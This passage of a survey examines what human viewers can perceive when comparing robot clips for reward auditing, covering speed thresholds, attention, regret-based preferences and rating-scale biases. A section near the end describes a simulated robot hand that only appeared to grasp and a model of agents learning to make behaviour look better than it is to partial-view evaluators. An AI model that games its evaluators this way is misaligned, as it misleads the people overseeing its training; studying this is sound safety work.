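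The size of the clip on the screen therefore affects how well people can judge speed. Suppose a clip 15 centimetres wide shows three metres of floor, and the viewer sits 60 centimetres away. A robot walking at 1 metre per second crosses the screen at 5 centimetres per second, or about 4.8 degrees per second, which is within the range where people judge speed well. If the annotation page shrinks the clip to 5 centimetres, the speed on the screen falls to 1.6 degrees per second and becomes harder to judge. If the camera follows the robot, the robot hardly moves on the screen, and the viewer has to work out its speed from the movement of the floor and the legs.

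Speed is rarely the only cue. If two robots cover the same course, the one that is 10% faster finishes in 9% less time. That difference alone helps little, because people usually need a difference of roughly 10% to tell apart intervals of around a second. If the clips are equally long, the faster robot travels further. Lee and colleagues say that observers in most speed experiments can use distance or duration, so some published speed thresholds may be thresholds for a combination of cues. This complicates vision research, but an auditor only wants viewers to answer correctly and can make the extra cues as obvious as possible.

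### Speeding up and slowing down

Two robots with the same average speed can still walk differently if one keeps speeding up and slowing down. People are much worse at noticing this variation than at noticing a difference in average speed.

Mueller and Timney measured how well people detect changes in speed. They tested seven people, including Mueller, after checking that all seven could do the task reliably. Each trial showed two displays of moving dots, one after the other, for 750 milliseconds each with a half-second gap. In one display the dots moved at a steady 10 degrees per second. In the other they sped up or slowed down throughout but averaged the same speed, so people could not use average speed to tell the displays apart. People had to say which display had changed speed. The dots moved left, right, outwards from the centre or inwards towards it, with the directions tested in separate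 blocks. After at least 80 practice trials, each person did 140 trials with acceleration and 140 with deceleration for every direction.

At the 75% threshold for rightward motion, the dots accelerated by 5.36 degrees per second every second. Over 0.75 seconds, their speed rose by 4.0 degrees per second, from 8 to 12, which is 40% of the average speed. The same conversion for the other conditions gives these thresholds.

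| Motion of the dots | Speeding up | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 38% | 40% |
| Right | 40% | 41% |
| Outwards | 27% | 28% |
| Inwards | 26% | 30% |

People did clearly better with outward and inward motion than with sideways motion. Speeding up and slowing down were about equally hard to see. Only seven people took part, but each gave many answers. An unpublished version of the experiment in which people knew which kind of change to expect gave very similar results.

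Other estimates vary widely. The lowest in the review by Lee and colleagues are changes in speed of around 20 to 25%. Gottsdanker and colleagues found thresholds from 26 to 157%, depending on the average speed and how long the target was visible. Schmerler found that the final speed had to be 2.3 to 3.2 times the initial speed for people to notice acceleration half the time. These experiments tested different things and used different cut-offs, so their results should not be averaged. But even the lowest estimate is well above the usual threshold for comparing two steady speeds.

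A change in speed within one display is much harder to see than a difference in speed between two displays. One explanation is that the visual system averages speed over short periods, which smooths the change away. The strongest evidence is an experiment by Snowden and Braddick, which Lee and colleagues describe. People could tell apart speeds that differed by as little as 6% when they appeared in separate displays, but the threshold rose to around 30% when one speed followed the other within a single display. An auditor who cares about steadiness could therefore show the fastest and slowest parts of a robot's walk as two separate clips.

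A walking robot usually speeds up and slows down many times, often once per step. The closest laboratory match is *Sensitivity to Acceleration in the Human Early Visual System* (Nakayama and Motoyoshi, 2017). Four people, one of them Nakayama, watched two striped patterns for two seconds and had to pick the one whose speed rose and fell rhythmically, at rates from once every four seconds to eight times a second. When the patterns were long enough to follow with attention, people were about equally sensitive to all rhythms up to two cycles per second and less sensitive to faster ones. When the patterns were short, people were most sensitive at around one cycle per second. Uneven speed may therefore be harder to see in a robot that takes four quick steps a second than in one that takes two, even if both vary their speed by the same percentage.

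### Towards the camera

A robot that walks towards the camera grows on the screen instead of crossing it. On a stereoscopic display, its images in the two eyes also move differently. Lee and colleagues found that adding this binocular information made a jump in speed harder to detect. Nine inexperienced people completed the experiment. They saw two displays, each showing a pair of vertical lines moving for one second, either sideways or towards the viewer, and judged in which one the speed had jumped halfway through.

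Average thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.37 of the speed after the jump, which is about 22 to 45% of the average speed, the measure used in the table above. The two experiments therefore gave roughly the same threshold, even though one used practised people and gradual changes and the other used inexperienced people and sudden changes.

The disadvantage of motion in depth may arise partly because an object coming towards the viewer moves much more slowly across the eye than one passing sideways at the same real speed. López-Moliner asked people in virtual-reality headsets to follow a white ball with their eyes. When the ball wandered at random, they followed its motion in depth less well than its sideways motion. When it moved in a straight line at constant speed, there was no significant difference, with Weber fractions of roughly 30% in both directions, and the remaining uncertainty was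 similar wherever the two kinds of motion were equally fast on the eye. Those Weber fractions come from eye movements rather than people's choices, and López-Moliner thinks the widely spaced speeds probably inflated them.

Ordinary flat video removes the binocular problem but not the slow image motion, so a side view is still the safer choice for judging how fast a robot walks. The better results with outward motion may not mean that a front view is better for judging whether the robot's speed is steady, because the dots in that experiment filled a large part of the visual field, and a small robot in the middle of a screen would not.

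### Errors in animated bodies

People know how bodies move, but they can't use this knowledge when judging dots on a black screen. In a task closer to the auditor's, animation researchers have added physical errors to recorded human movement and asked viewers whether it looks wrong.

Reitsma and Pollard (2003), in *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, ran this kind of test on animated jumps. Viewers noticed errors in horizontal speed more easily than in vertical speed, and added acceleration more easily than deceleration. The second result differs from what Mueller and Timney found with dots. The results need not conflict, since a jumping person who suddenly gains speed in mid-air breaks a familiar rule of motion, and no such rule applies to a cloud of dots.

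Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard (2008), in *Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors*, applied identical flight paths to three types of character. Larger errors were more visible on all three, but viewers were more sensitive to some errors on the more human-like characters. Seeing the character prepare for the jump may have been part of the reason. Viewers of robots may likewise notice a fault in a humanoid but miss the same fault in a wheeled base or a mechanical arm.

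*Perceptual Evaluation of Motion Editing for Realistic Throwing Animations* (2019 release) reports that viewers tolerated a ball that left a virtual person's hand too fast better than one that left too slowly, particularly for underarm throws. When a ramp replaced the person, the pattern reversed. Eyesight can hardly explain the reversal, because the change was in the launcher. More likely, viewers compared the ball's motion with what they expected from a person or a ramp. Someone auditing an unfamiliar robot has weaker expectations, and some of them will be wrong.

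Some of these errors don't involve speed. *FauxThrow* (2022), a study of balls that leave the hand at the wrong moment, cites earlier findings that delayed reactions to a collision and wrong angles also make a simulated event less plausible. *Perceptual thresholds for foot slipping in animated characters* applies the classical threshold method to feet that slide along the floor when they should stay still. Foot sliding is a common fault in simulated walking, and it could affect a robot's reward if the real floor has more grip than the simulated one.

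All these experiments measure whether people notice that something looks wrong. An auditor also needs to know which of two clips is better, and a viewer can find both odd without being able to rank them.

### Divided attention and rare events

Viewers in threshold experiments know what to look for and usually have nothing else to do. Nakayama and Motoyoshi gave people a second task, identifying two digits in a rapid stream of letters while they judged the moving patterns. People got the digits right 96% of the time but became less sensitive to speed variations at four of the six rhythms, with no clear loss at one cycle per second. An annotator watching a robot's posture may likewise miss slow changes in its speed.

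In another of their experiments, people searched for one dot whose speed varied among eight that moved steadily. The variation was large, 60% either side of the average, and people still missed many targets at the slowest and fastest rhythms. They also reported a target in 11.6% of displays that had none. Watching nine robots at once to save time would probably lead to similar misses and false alarms.

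Unexpected events are even easier to miss. In *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Simons and Chabris asked 192 people to count the passes in a short film of a ball game. A person in a gorilla suit, or a woman with an umbrella, walked through the players, and 46% of viewers did not report it. Later experiments by Nartker and colleagues suggest that some of these people saw more than they reported. An audit can collect some of this unreported information with little extra effort by asking a specific question after the main comparison, such as "Did either robot touch the table?"

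People often miss rare events even when they are looking for them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that many of these misses occurred because people had got used to pressing "no" and pressed it by mistake. When people could correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used more realistic pictures of luggage, the option to correct did not solve the problem. An undo button is therefore worth having, but relying on it would be unwise for robot videos, which are at least as cluttered.

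False alarms also matter. Suppose one clip in a hundred contains a dangerous movement, and annotators flag clips at the rates Nartker and colleagues found, about 71% for an object that was there and 7% for one that wasn't. Out of 10,000 clips, they flag 71 of the 100 dangerous ones and 693 of the harmless ones. Only about 9% of the flagged clips are dangerous, and 29 dangerous clips get through. Checking the flagged clips again can remove the false alarms but won't find those 29. To estimate how many they are missing, auditors can mix in clips with known faults, although adding too many would make faults less rare and the test too easy.

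### Two gaits

Suppose the robot has two gaits. Gait A moves at a steady 1.0 metres per second. Gait B averages 1.1 metres per second but varies between 0.99 and 1.21, a range of 20% of the average. When viewers see both from the side, do they notice the difference in average speed or the variation?

The table converts the laboratory thresholds into expected accuracy, assuming that sensitivity grows in proportion to the difference and, more doubtfully, that thresholds measured with dots also apply to robots.

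| Question | Practised viewers | Inexperienced viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Which robot is faster? (10% difference) | 83–95% correct | 69% correct |
| Which robot's speed varies? (20% variation) | about 63% correct | roughly 62–73% correct |

A practised viewer probably sees that B is faster but hardly notices that it is less steady. For inexperienced viewers, the two differences are about equally hard to see, and both are below or close to the threshold. The inexperienced viewers' figure for varying speed is less certain because it comes from Lee and colleagues' experiment with a single sudden jump. The gradual rise and fall of speed in a gait is likely to be harder to notice, so the true figure may well be nearer the bottom of the range.

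Now suppose that steadiness matters, perhaps because the robot carries drinks, and that the robot loses 1 point for every five percentage points of variation. If it earns 10 points per second for each metre per second of speed and has no other penalties, a two-second clip of A has a return of 20. B earns 22 for speed but loses 4 for variation, leaving 18, so A is better. But viewers who judge only by speed pick B 69% of the time if they are inexperienced and 83 to 95% of the time if they are practised. Training people to judge speed would therefore make this audit worse unless they also learned to see the variation.

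These figures are too favourable in some ways. The people in the experiments knew which feature to judge, the displays contained little else, and several studies gave feedback after every answer. An annotator has to watch speed, posture and feet together, often without knowing which matters. The figures may be too pessimistic in other ways. The dots were visible for a second or less in most of the comparisons, while a clip can last longer and viewers can replay it. Real scenes also have floor tiles, shadows and footsteps, which help people judge movement. It is hard to tell which influences are stronger without testing people on the robot itself.

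An auditor can make these differences easier to see, though. If both clips start at the same line on a tiled floor, B is 20 centimetres ahead after two seconds, and viewers can use the tiles to compare speeds. To compare steadiness, they need a different aid, such as a graph of speed under each clip. They are then reading a measurement rather than judging a movement, which is fine for finding out whether people care about steadiness, but not whether they would have noticed it without the graph.

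## Experiments in which people compare robots and simulated agents

Thresholds for moving dots are only weak evidence of what people can see in a clip of a robot. Very few researchers have tested people on robot clips with a known difference between them. Kadokawa and colleagues came closest because they needed to know which questions people can't answer. Their training method, DAPPER, is designed to avoid those questions.

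### Four-legged gaits and a reference video

Researchers trained a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog, to walk in 25 ways, combining five body heights from 29 to 61 centimetres with five tilts from −8 to 8 degrees. A reference video at the top of the screen showed the target gait, with the body level and 45 centimetres high. Two other gaits appeared below it, and people picked the one closer to the reference or chose "can't decide". They had to consider both height and tilt, but could decide which mattered more. Five people answered the same 105 questions, taking about seven seconds per answer.

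The researchers gave each gait an error score,

e = (height error / 40 cm + tilt error / 20°) / √2,

and defined the distance between two gaits as the difference between their scores. If closeness to the reference is the reward, this distance is the return gap.

With the closest pairs, people chose "can't decide" about 60% of the time. This share fell as the distance grew, and above 0.4 none of the five people chose it. When they made a choice, they were right more than 80% of the time at every distance, and always above 0.3.

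If two gaits differ only in height error, a distance of 0.2 is a difference of about 11 centimetres, a quarter of the target height. If they differ only in tilt error, it is 5.7 degrees. A distance of 0.4 would require a difference of 23 centimetres or 11 degrees, but no gait in the test was meant to be more than 16 centimetres or 8 degrees off target, so two gaits could be that far apart only if one was worse in both height and tilt.

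| First gait | Second gait | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 37 cm, level | 53 cm, level | 0 |
| 45 cm, level | 53 cm, level | 0.14 |
| 45 cm, level | 61 cm, level | 0.28 |
| 45 cm, level | 61 cm, tilted 4° | 0.42 |
| 45 cm, level | 61 cm, tilted 8° | 0.57 |

These five distances would have been the only possible ones if every gait had matched its settings exactly. Trained robots miss their settings slightly, which spreads the values out, but few pairs can have fallen between 0.3 and 0.4. The two cut-offs therefore probably divide the pairs in much the same way, and the true limit could lie anywhere between the distances in the third and fourth rows.

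In the first row, the two robots differ in height by 16 centimetres, which is easy to see, but both are 8 centimetres off target, so "can't decide" is the correct answer. Some of the 60% were probably answers of this kind.

People also knew more about the closest pairs than the 60% rate of "can't decide" answers suggests. Suppose 80% of the choices they did make were right. If they had been forced to choose every time, and had guessed when they couldn't decide, they would have been right 62% of the time. The formulas for an "about equal" button give 70%, because they assume that people who decline to choose still have a weak impression. Both figures are below the JND level but well above guessing. An analyst who treats every pair below some cut-off as unanswerable would therefore throw away usable answers.

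Some answers scored as wrong may have been differences of opinion. For example, the error score favours a robot at the right height with a 4-degree tilt over a level robot that is 16 centimetres too tall. Anyone who minds tilt more than twice as much as height, on the scale of the error score, will pick the level robot, and the instructions allowed that. The accuracy figures therefore probably understate how well people saw the gaits.

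The reference video makes the result cleaner than most audits would be, because everyone judged against the same target and nobody had to remember what good walking looked like. But it also added a step, because people had to compare two errors instead of two robots. They would surely do better than 11 centimetres if asked only which robot is taller. People asked which gait is better, without a reference, might well do worse than the five people did here.

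Five people are also too few to show how much viewers differ. Even if 45% of all viewers sometimes failed to decide at distances above 0.4, a sample of five would include none of them about one time in twenty. Only two features varied, and Kadokawa and colleagues expect people to need larger differences when there are more features to watch, which seems likely for ordinary robot videos.

### Researchers who label their own clips

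Two other experiments used the reward functions that come with standard simulated tasks. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) watched pairs of 1.5-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. In one of the tasks, a two-legged "cheetah" has to run as fast as possible. The researchers answered 60 questions for each size of gap between the two clips' true returns, and their answers matched the true returns less often as the gap got smaller.

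In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in which labellers could skip a pair. The tasks involved a robot arm turning a dial, an arm hammering a nail and a two-legged walker. The labellers saw 20 pairs at each gap, over three random seeds.

| Task | Return gaps tested | Share of the largest possible return |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial, hammering a nail | 300, 100, 10 | 60%, 20%, 2% |
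| Walking | 30, 10, 1 | 60%, 20%, 2% |

The last column follows from the task design. A clip has 50 steps, and each step earns at most 10 points with the arms and 1 point with the walker. As the gap shrank, the labellers skipped more pairs and made more mistakes on the pairs they answered, which suggests that a skip button doesn't filter out all the bad answers.

Neither experiment can establish a threshold. With 60 answers at a true accuracy of 75%, the observed accuracy could plausibly be from 64% to 86%, and with 20 answers the uncertainty is nearly twice as large. The labellers were the researchers, and neither paper reports how many there were. They knew the tasks well, so ordinary annotators would probably do worse. They also expected small gaps to be hard to judge, which may have made them more willing to skip those comparisons.

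A bigger problem is that the instructions and the reward could disagree. Labellers comparing walker clips had to choose the robot that stood more stably. They were to consider speed or smoothness only if the two were equally stable, and upright posture only after that. The reward combines such qualities into one number. As an invented example, suppose clip A earns 20 points for standing and 5 for moving, while clip B earns 19 and 9. B has the higher total, 28 against 25, but a labeller who sees everything and follows the instructions picks A. Such conflicts matter most when the reward gap is small. When one robot is walking and the other has fallen over, the walking robot scores higher on every part of the reward. So agreement could fall at small gaps even if labellers perceived every difference, and it's hard to tell how much of the fall is perceptual.

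The choice of pairs also strongly affects how often people succeed. In another test with the walker, labellers who knew the task gave 100 answers in each of three runs. When software picked the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most, the labellers skipped 47% of the pairs and contradicted the true return on 33% of the rest. When the CLARIFY software picked pairs it predicted would be clear, they skipped 37% and contradicted the true return on 13% of the rest.

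The earlier S-EPOA paper offers an explanation. Suppose several reward models estimate the return of each clip with equally large random errors. If one clip is far better, nearly all the models will rank it higher. If the two clips are almost equal, small errors are enough to make the models disagree. Picking the pairs with the most disagreement therefore tends to pick those with the smallest return gaps, which people judge worst. Christiano and colleagues selected pairs in roughly this way, as do many later systems. An auditor who reuses that method will test people on the pairs they judge worst, and shouldn't take the resulting error rate as typical.

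### Same sum, different choice

So far, an answer that contradicts the true return has counted as a mistake. That is fair only if people are trying to judge return, and there is good evidence that they often aren't.

The evidence comes from the driving game in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, where the relevant details are easy to see. A delivery van moves around a ten-by-ten grid that contains coins and a goal worth 50 points. Brick squares take away an extra point, a roadblock takes away 1 and hitting a sheep takes away 50. Reaching the goal or hitting a sheep ends the game. People learned these values as amounts of money and drove the van themselves on practice maps. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. The researchers removed anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers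 from 50 people.

They compared summed reward with regret, the shortfall from the best possible play, as explanations of the answers. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (summed reward + V(end)),

where V is the return that a perfect player would still collect from that position.

Suppose the van is four moves from its destination, each move loses 1 point, and arriving earns nothing. A perfect player would score −4. In clip A, the van drives two squares towards the destination. It has lost 2 points and a perfect player would lose 2 more, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. In clip B, the van drives two squares the wrong way. It has also lost 2 points, but it is now six moves away, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. Most people would choose A, although a person who judged the clips by their summed rewards would have no preference, because the sums are equal.

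Regret predicted people's answers slightly better than summed reward did. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position. On a typical pair, regret gave a probability of 57% to the answer the person chose, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for a coin toss. (These are geometric means, calculated from the reported prediction losses.) Both rules leave much of the variation unexplained. The researchers had made the best route hard to work out from most squares, so even a person who tried to judge by regret would often have got it wrong.

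The same thing can happen with a robot. Suppose two clips show it walking at the same speed, with the same number of jolts and the same average lean, but one ends as the robot starts to topple. The summed rewards are equal because the fall comes after the clip ends, yet any sensible viewer would prefer the other clip. If the toppling robot had walked slightly faster, its summed reward would have been higher, and the viewer's choice would count as an error. The S-EPOA and CLARIFY tests may include some errors of this kind, especially among the pairs with the smallest gaps in summed reward.

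Auditors can avoid much of this problem by showing complete attempts. If both clips start from the same state and run until the task is over, and actions have predictable results, the two rules always favour the same clip, because nothing is left to happen afterwards. However, a single jolt is harder to notice in a longer clip, and a robot that walks indefinitely has no complete attempt to show.

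When luck is involved, summed reward and regret can rank even complete attempts differently. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a higher summed reward than someone who kept their money, but also higher regret, because buying the ticket was a poor decision. Regret is based on how each action compares on average with the best one available, regardless of how the draw turned out.

### Changing how people judge

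Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same van in several experiments to test whether people can switch from one rule to the other when asked, leaving the reward unchanged. If people can switch, a fixed limit of perception can't explain why their judgments disagree with return.

In the first experiment, 42 people saw only the clips, 39 also saw each clip's summed reward, and 43 saw its regret. The researchers did not tell anyone to use the numbers. In the second, they trained people to work out either summed reward or regret. These people calculated it for a few clips, then practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12. Each person then judged 50 pairs without seeing any numbers, answering a question such as "which path has the highest score so far?" Each group had ten people, and every group judged the same 500 pairs.

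A third experiment used the same training but tested people on a new game, with a spaceship and different rewards. A fourth changed only the wording of the question. Nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?", nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and nine answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often people's answers matched each rule. The first figure in each cell is for people who judged in their own way, and the second is for people whom the researchers steered towards that rule.

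| Method | Match with summed reward | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training, same game | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, new game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Different question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

In the van game, people without training or on-screen help matched summed reward only about half the time. People who had learned to add up the score matched it 76% of the time on the same 500 pairs, also without on-screen help. The training changed what they looked for and how they combined it, not how well they could see. An auditor who took the true return as the standard might therefore wrongly conclude from the untrained result that people could hardly see what the van was doing.

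The effect on an audit would be large. Ignoring ties, a match of 54% gives a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of about 0.07, and a match of 76% gives 0.51, even though the audited reward is the true one in both cases. The coefficient can therefore be low merely because people compared the behaviours by a different criterion from the one in the formula.

Even with the summed rewards printed next to the clips, a quarter of the answers didn't match them. Some people may have ignored the numbers, since they hadn't been asked to use them. Others may have been careless, or have faced pairs with equal totals, which gave no basis for choosing either clip. Researchers who find a similar rate of disagreement in an experiment without this comparison therefore can't assume that perceptual limits caused it.

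Trained people did not always agree with the rule they followed. When asked how often they agreed with it, on a scale from 1 to 7, those trained to add up the score averaged 4.2 and those trained on regret averaged 6.3. This fits the finding that people already lean towards regret, which may explain why steering them towards it had less effect. Steering towards regret had no effect in the new game, and fatigue is a plausible explanation, because people trained on regret found it harder to concentrate there and rated their own ability to apply the rule lower than the other group did. However, they had also started closer to the rule.

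Rewording the question takes much less effort than training, but it had smaller and less predictable effects. Asking about "immediate outcomes" moved answers towards summed reward, while asking about "decision-making" made no clear difference. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would count where the van ended up, including by luck. The only significant change was towards regret, the rule that ignores luck. A particular wording is worth testing on pairs where the rules disagree before using it to collect thousands of answers.

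The groups in the experiments after the first were small, so only large effects show clearly. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the wording experiment for misunderstanding the game or preferring to hit a sheep. In the training experiment, only 1 of 11 people in the regret training failed these checks, compared with 9 of 19 in each of the other two groups. The regret training may have helped people understand the game itself, or the groups may have ended up with different kinds of people. An audit with a complicated robot needs such checks at least as much, since over half of the recruits in the wording experiment failed them on a simple grid game.

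In the same-game experiment, people trained to judge by summed reward, as most reward models assume people do, followed that rule more closely. But the reward functions fitted to their answers produced good driving less often than those fitted to untrained people's answers. The likely reason is that comparing equally long clips by summed reward can't reveal a constant added to every move. If a van loses 1 point per move, adding 2 points makes it gain 1 point per move, so it does best by never arriving. A person who judges by regret notices when the van drives away from its destination. Their answers can therefore rule out such a reward, even though some may look like errors when judged by summed reward.

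It makes sense for an auditor to decide which rule the reward is supposed to satisfy and then ask about that rule directly. To check whether the formula adds up the right things, the auditor can ask viewers who know the values, "Which path earned more?" To check whether the agent behaves well, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" is a closer fit, and the auditor should compare the answers with each path's regret.

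### What the camera leaves out

Viewers can see everything in the van game, but images of robots may omit the fact needed to compare them, as happened with OpenAI's simulated hand that only appeared to grasp its object. From the wrong angle, a real grasp and a fake one can produce the same image. Viewers' sensitivity to the difference is then zero, even if they are experts, and slower playback or a larger screen does not help.

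People still answer such questions because they fill in what they can't see. Suppose a real grasp is worth 10 points and a fake one nothing, and a viewer believes that nine out of ten such pictures show a real grasp. The viewer will value the clip at about 9 points. If the other clip clearly shows a weak grasp worth 5, a Bradley–Terry chooser with β = 1 prefers the clip with the hidden grasp 98% of the time. If that grasp is fake, the chosen clip is worth 5 points less than the other. A more consistent viewer, with a higher β, would make this mistake even more often, whereas with ordinary perceptual errors, less noise improves accuracy.

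Training can also make viewers' trust in the picture outdated. Fake grasps may be rare at first, so this trust is reasonable. But if viewers' answers reward fake grasps, the agent produces more of them, and the pictures become less reliable while viewers go on trusting them.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives a general model of evaluators who see only part of what happened. In this model, a person chooses by the return they expect, given what they saw and what they believe about the rest. An agent that learns from such a person can go wrong by making its behaviour look better than it is, as the robot hand did, or by putting effort into making good behaviour visible. Suppose a real grasp is worth 10 points, viewers value a hidden grasp at 7 on average, and turning the hand towards the camera loses 2 points. Viewers then value a visible grasp at 10 − 2 = 8 points, more than a hidden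 one, so the agent learns to turn. This lowers the true return from 10 to 8, but viewers would see nothing wrong with either clip.

According to the theory, analysts who know exactly what viewers could see and what viewers assumed about the rest can sometimes recover the true return function, up to a constant. In other cases, several return functions fit the answers equally well, no matter how many answers the analysts collect. The robot hand problem is easy to fix by adding a camera or drawing lines that show depth, but such problems are much harder to fix when nobody has realised that viewers are missing information.

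Hidden information may have affected the robot-arm experiments too. Whether a gripper has reached a dial depends partly on depth, which a flat video shows poorly. In a pair with a small return gap, the gripper's distance from the camera could differ by a centimetre, and even a careful labeller might have been unable to see the difference.

An auditor can test for this by again showing the pairs that people ranked differently from the reward, this time from a second angle or with a contact sensor reading. If people change their answers, the first video probably left something out. If they still prefer the same clip, a factual question such as "Did the hand lift the object?" can show whether they couldn't see what happened or judged it by a different rule, as the question about walking speed did.

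## Experiments on rating scales, order and context

An auditor can ask people to score each clip out of ten instead of asking which of two clips is better. Scoring ten clips takes ten answers, while comparing every pair takes 45. A score also seems to show how good a clip is, not just where it ranks, but raters have no fixed standard for a "7" and decide what deserves one partly by looking at the other clips.

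### One clip, two scores

The psychologist Allen Parducci described how people do this in the 1960s. In his range–frequency theory, a judgment J is a compromise between an item's position in the range and its rank. *Being paid relatively well most of the time* gives the formula as

J = w × R + (1 − w) × F.

R is the item's distance from the lowest item in the set, as a fraction of the distance from the lowest to the highest, and F is its rank from the bottom, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The weight w also lies between 0 and 1 and is often near 0.5 in experiments.

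Suppose two people each score six robot clips. In both sets, the worst clip has a return of 10, the best has a return of 30, and another has a return of 20. With w = 0.5 and J rescaled to run from 1 to 10, the theory predicts these scores for the clip with a return of 20.

| Other clips in the set | R | F | J | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly poor: 10, 12, 14, 16, 30 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 6.85 |
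| Mostly good: 10, 24, 26, 28, 30 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 4.15 |

The clip loses almost three points because its neighbours are better. Each person still ranks their own six clips correctly, but merging the two lists causes mistakes. The second person rates the 24-point clip at 5.95, which is lower than the first person's rating of the 20-point clip.

The scores also distort the distances between returns. In the mostly poor set, raising the return from 10 to 12, where behaviours are crowded, adds 1.35 to the score, or 0.68 per point of return. Raising it from 20 to 30, where they are sparse, adds 3.15, or 0.32 per point. A reward model fitted directly to these scores would exaggerate differences between the kinds of behaviour that raters saw most often.

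Adding five points to every clip changes neither R nor F. If one group scores an old version of an agent and another group scores a uniformly better new version, the theory predicts identical scores. Auditors can guard against this by mixing clips of both versions in every set.

*Being paid relatively well most of the time* reports that judgments of sweetness, tips, wages and personality support the theory. *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?* applies it to students' satisfaction with their courses. The right weight for robot clips may not be 0.5, but any weight between 0 and 1 makes a clip's score depend on the other clips in the set.

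### How many points a scale needs

Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) reviews experiments in which people had to identify single items, such as tones of different pitch, by number. Listeners never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more.

Miller measured performance in bits. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely options, and two bits between four. As the number of tones grew, the information in people's answers levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to identifying six tones perfectly. Across the simple attributes he reviewed, the average was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories, with a range of 3 to 15 categories. For the angle of a line, the closest of these attributes to a robot's lean, people distinguished about seven angles (2.8 bits) at a brief glance and about ten (3.3 bits) with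 five seconds to look.

Giving people more numbers to choose from did not make their judgements more informative. In one experiment, people judged the position of a pointer between two marks. Their answers conveyed about 3.25 bits whether they could use any number from 0 to 100 or only the positions that actually occurred. Miller thought such results broadly supported psychologists' habit of using seven-point scales.

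Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005) point out in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* that people can easily tell two neighbouring items apart and still mix them up when the same items belong to a larger set, so poor eyesight or hearing can't explain the limit. Spreading the items further apart barely helps. In one experiment they review, listeners did almost equally well whether the tones ranged from 420 to 563 hertz or from 363 to 652 hertz.

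Their explanation is that people don't keep a lasting internal scale. They judge how far the current item differs from the previous one, then add that difference to the previous correct answer, which the experimenter has just told them. Other psychologists dispute this explanation, though not the limit itself. *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007) accepts that the model predicts most of the classic patterns in people's choices but objects that it does not predict how long they take. Another objection was that accuracy after a large jump between items is higher than the model seemed to predict. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that with better parameter estimates the model does predict an increase, but one that is too small. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* presents two later experiments as evidence against the account.

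If raters work this way, scoring without feedback should be less accurate than the laboratory results suggest. A rater who never learns the right score can only add each difference to their own last answer, so errors accumulate. With an independent error of half a point per clip, the typical error after 16 clips would be 0.5 × √16 = 2 points. Real raters probably drift less, because they also remember earlier clips and notice when they reach the end of the scale. Showing a reference clip with a known score from time to time would give them a new starting point.

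People can be much better at comparing walking speeds than at identifying them. Suppose clips range from 1 to 3 metres per second and a rater can sort them into 6.5 equal classes, Miller's average. Each class then covers about an 18% change in speed. Two robots whose speeds differ by 10% would fall into the same class 44% of the time, even if the rater never made a mistake. In the dot experiments, however, practised viewers could tell such speeds apart in 83 to 95% of direct comparisons.

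For one rater judging one attribute, a scale of about seven points therefore seems enough. Ten points do little harm, but a hundred would mostly record noise. An average over many raters can still be finer than any one person's scale, because people place the boundaries between categories differently.

Separate scales for speed, smoothness and posture should convey more information than one long scale for overall quality. In an experiment with tones that differed in six ways, listeners rated each attribute separately and conveyed 7.2 bits in total, enough to identify about 150 tones. But each attribute added much less than it would have if judged alone. Similarly, people tasting solutions conveyed 1.9 bits about saltiness by itself and only 2.3 bits about saltiness and sweetness together.

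### Earlier clips

In every experiment Stewart and colleagues know of where people identified single items with less than perfect accuracy, the order of the items strongly affected the answers. People answer as if the current item were closer to the previous one. They underestimate a loud tone that follows a soft one and overestimate a soft tone that follows a loud one. Items further back have a weaker effect in the opposite direction. *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, by the same authors, also reports strong order effects when people only had to sort simple items into categories.

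The pull towards the previous item grows when items are hard to see. In one experiment with lines, it became stronger when the researchers made the lines dimmer and showed them more briefly. Judgements of a clip in which the robot is small or partly hidden may therefore depend more on the previous clip.

Laboratory feedback may inflate the effect, because people's answers drift towards the last correct answer even when they guess with nothing to look at. Annotators rarely get such feedback, but they may still be affected, because a similar pull appears in magnitude estimation, where people assign numbers to the strength of what they perceive.

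An auditor can check for carry-over by showing clips in random order and comparing each score with other raters' average score for the clip just before it. Because the order is random, the two should be unrelated unless the previous clip affects the score. If scores rise after good clips and fall after bad ones, there is carry-over.

The first few clips may affect ratings for longer. Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026), in *Early impressions count*, had 27 people sort whole numbers into five ordered bins, 30 numbers at a time, and 26 people do the same with arcs of a circle. They conclude that the way people used the bins for the first five or ten items often lasted until the thirtieth. A person's count of items in a bin after five trials correlated with their count after 30, at 0.38 to 0.62 for numbers and 0.62 to 0.76 for arcs.

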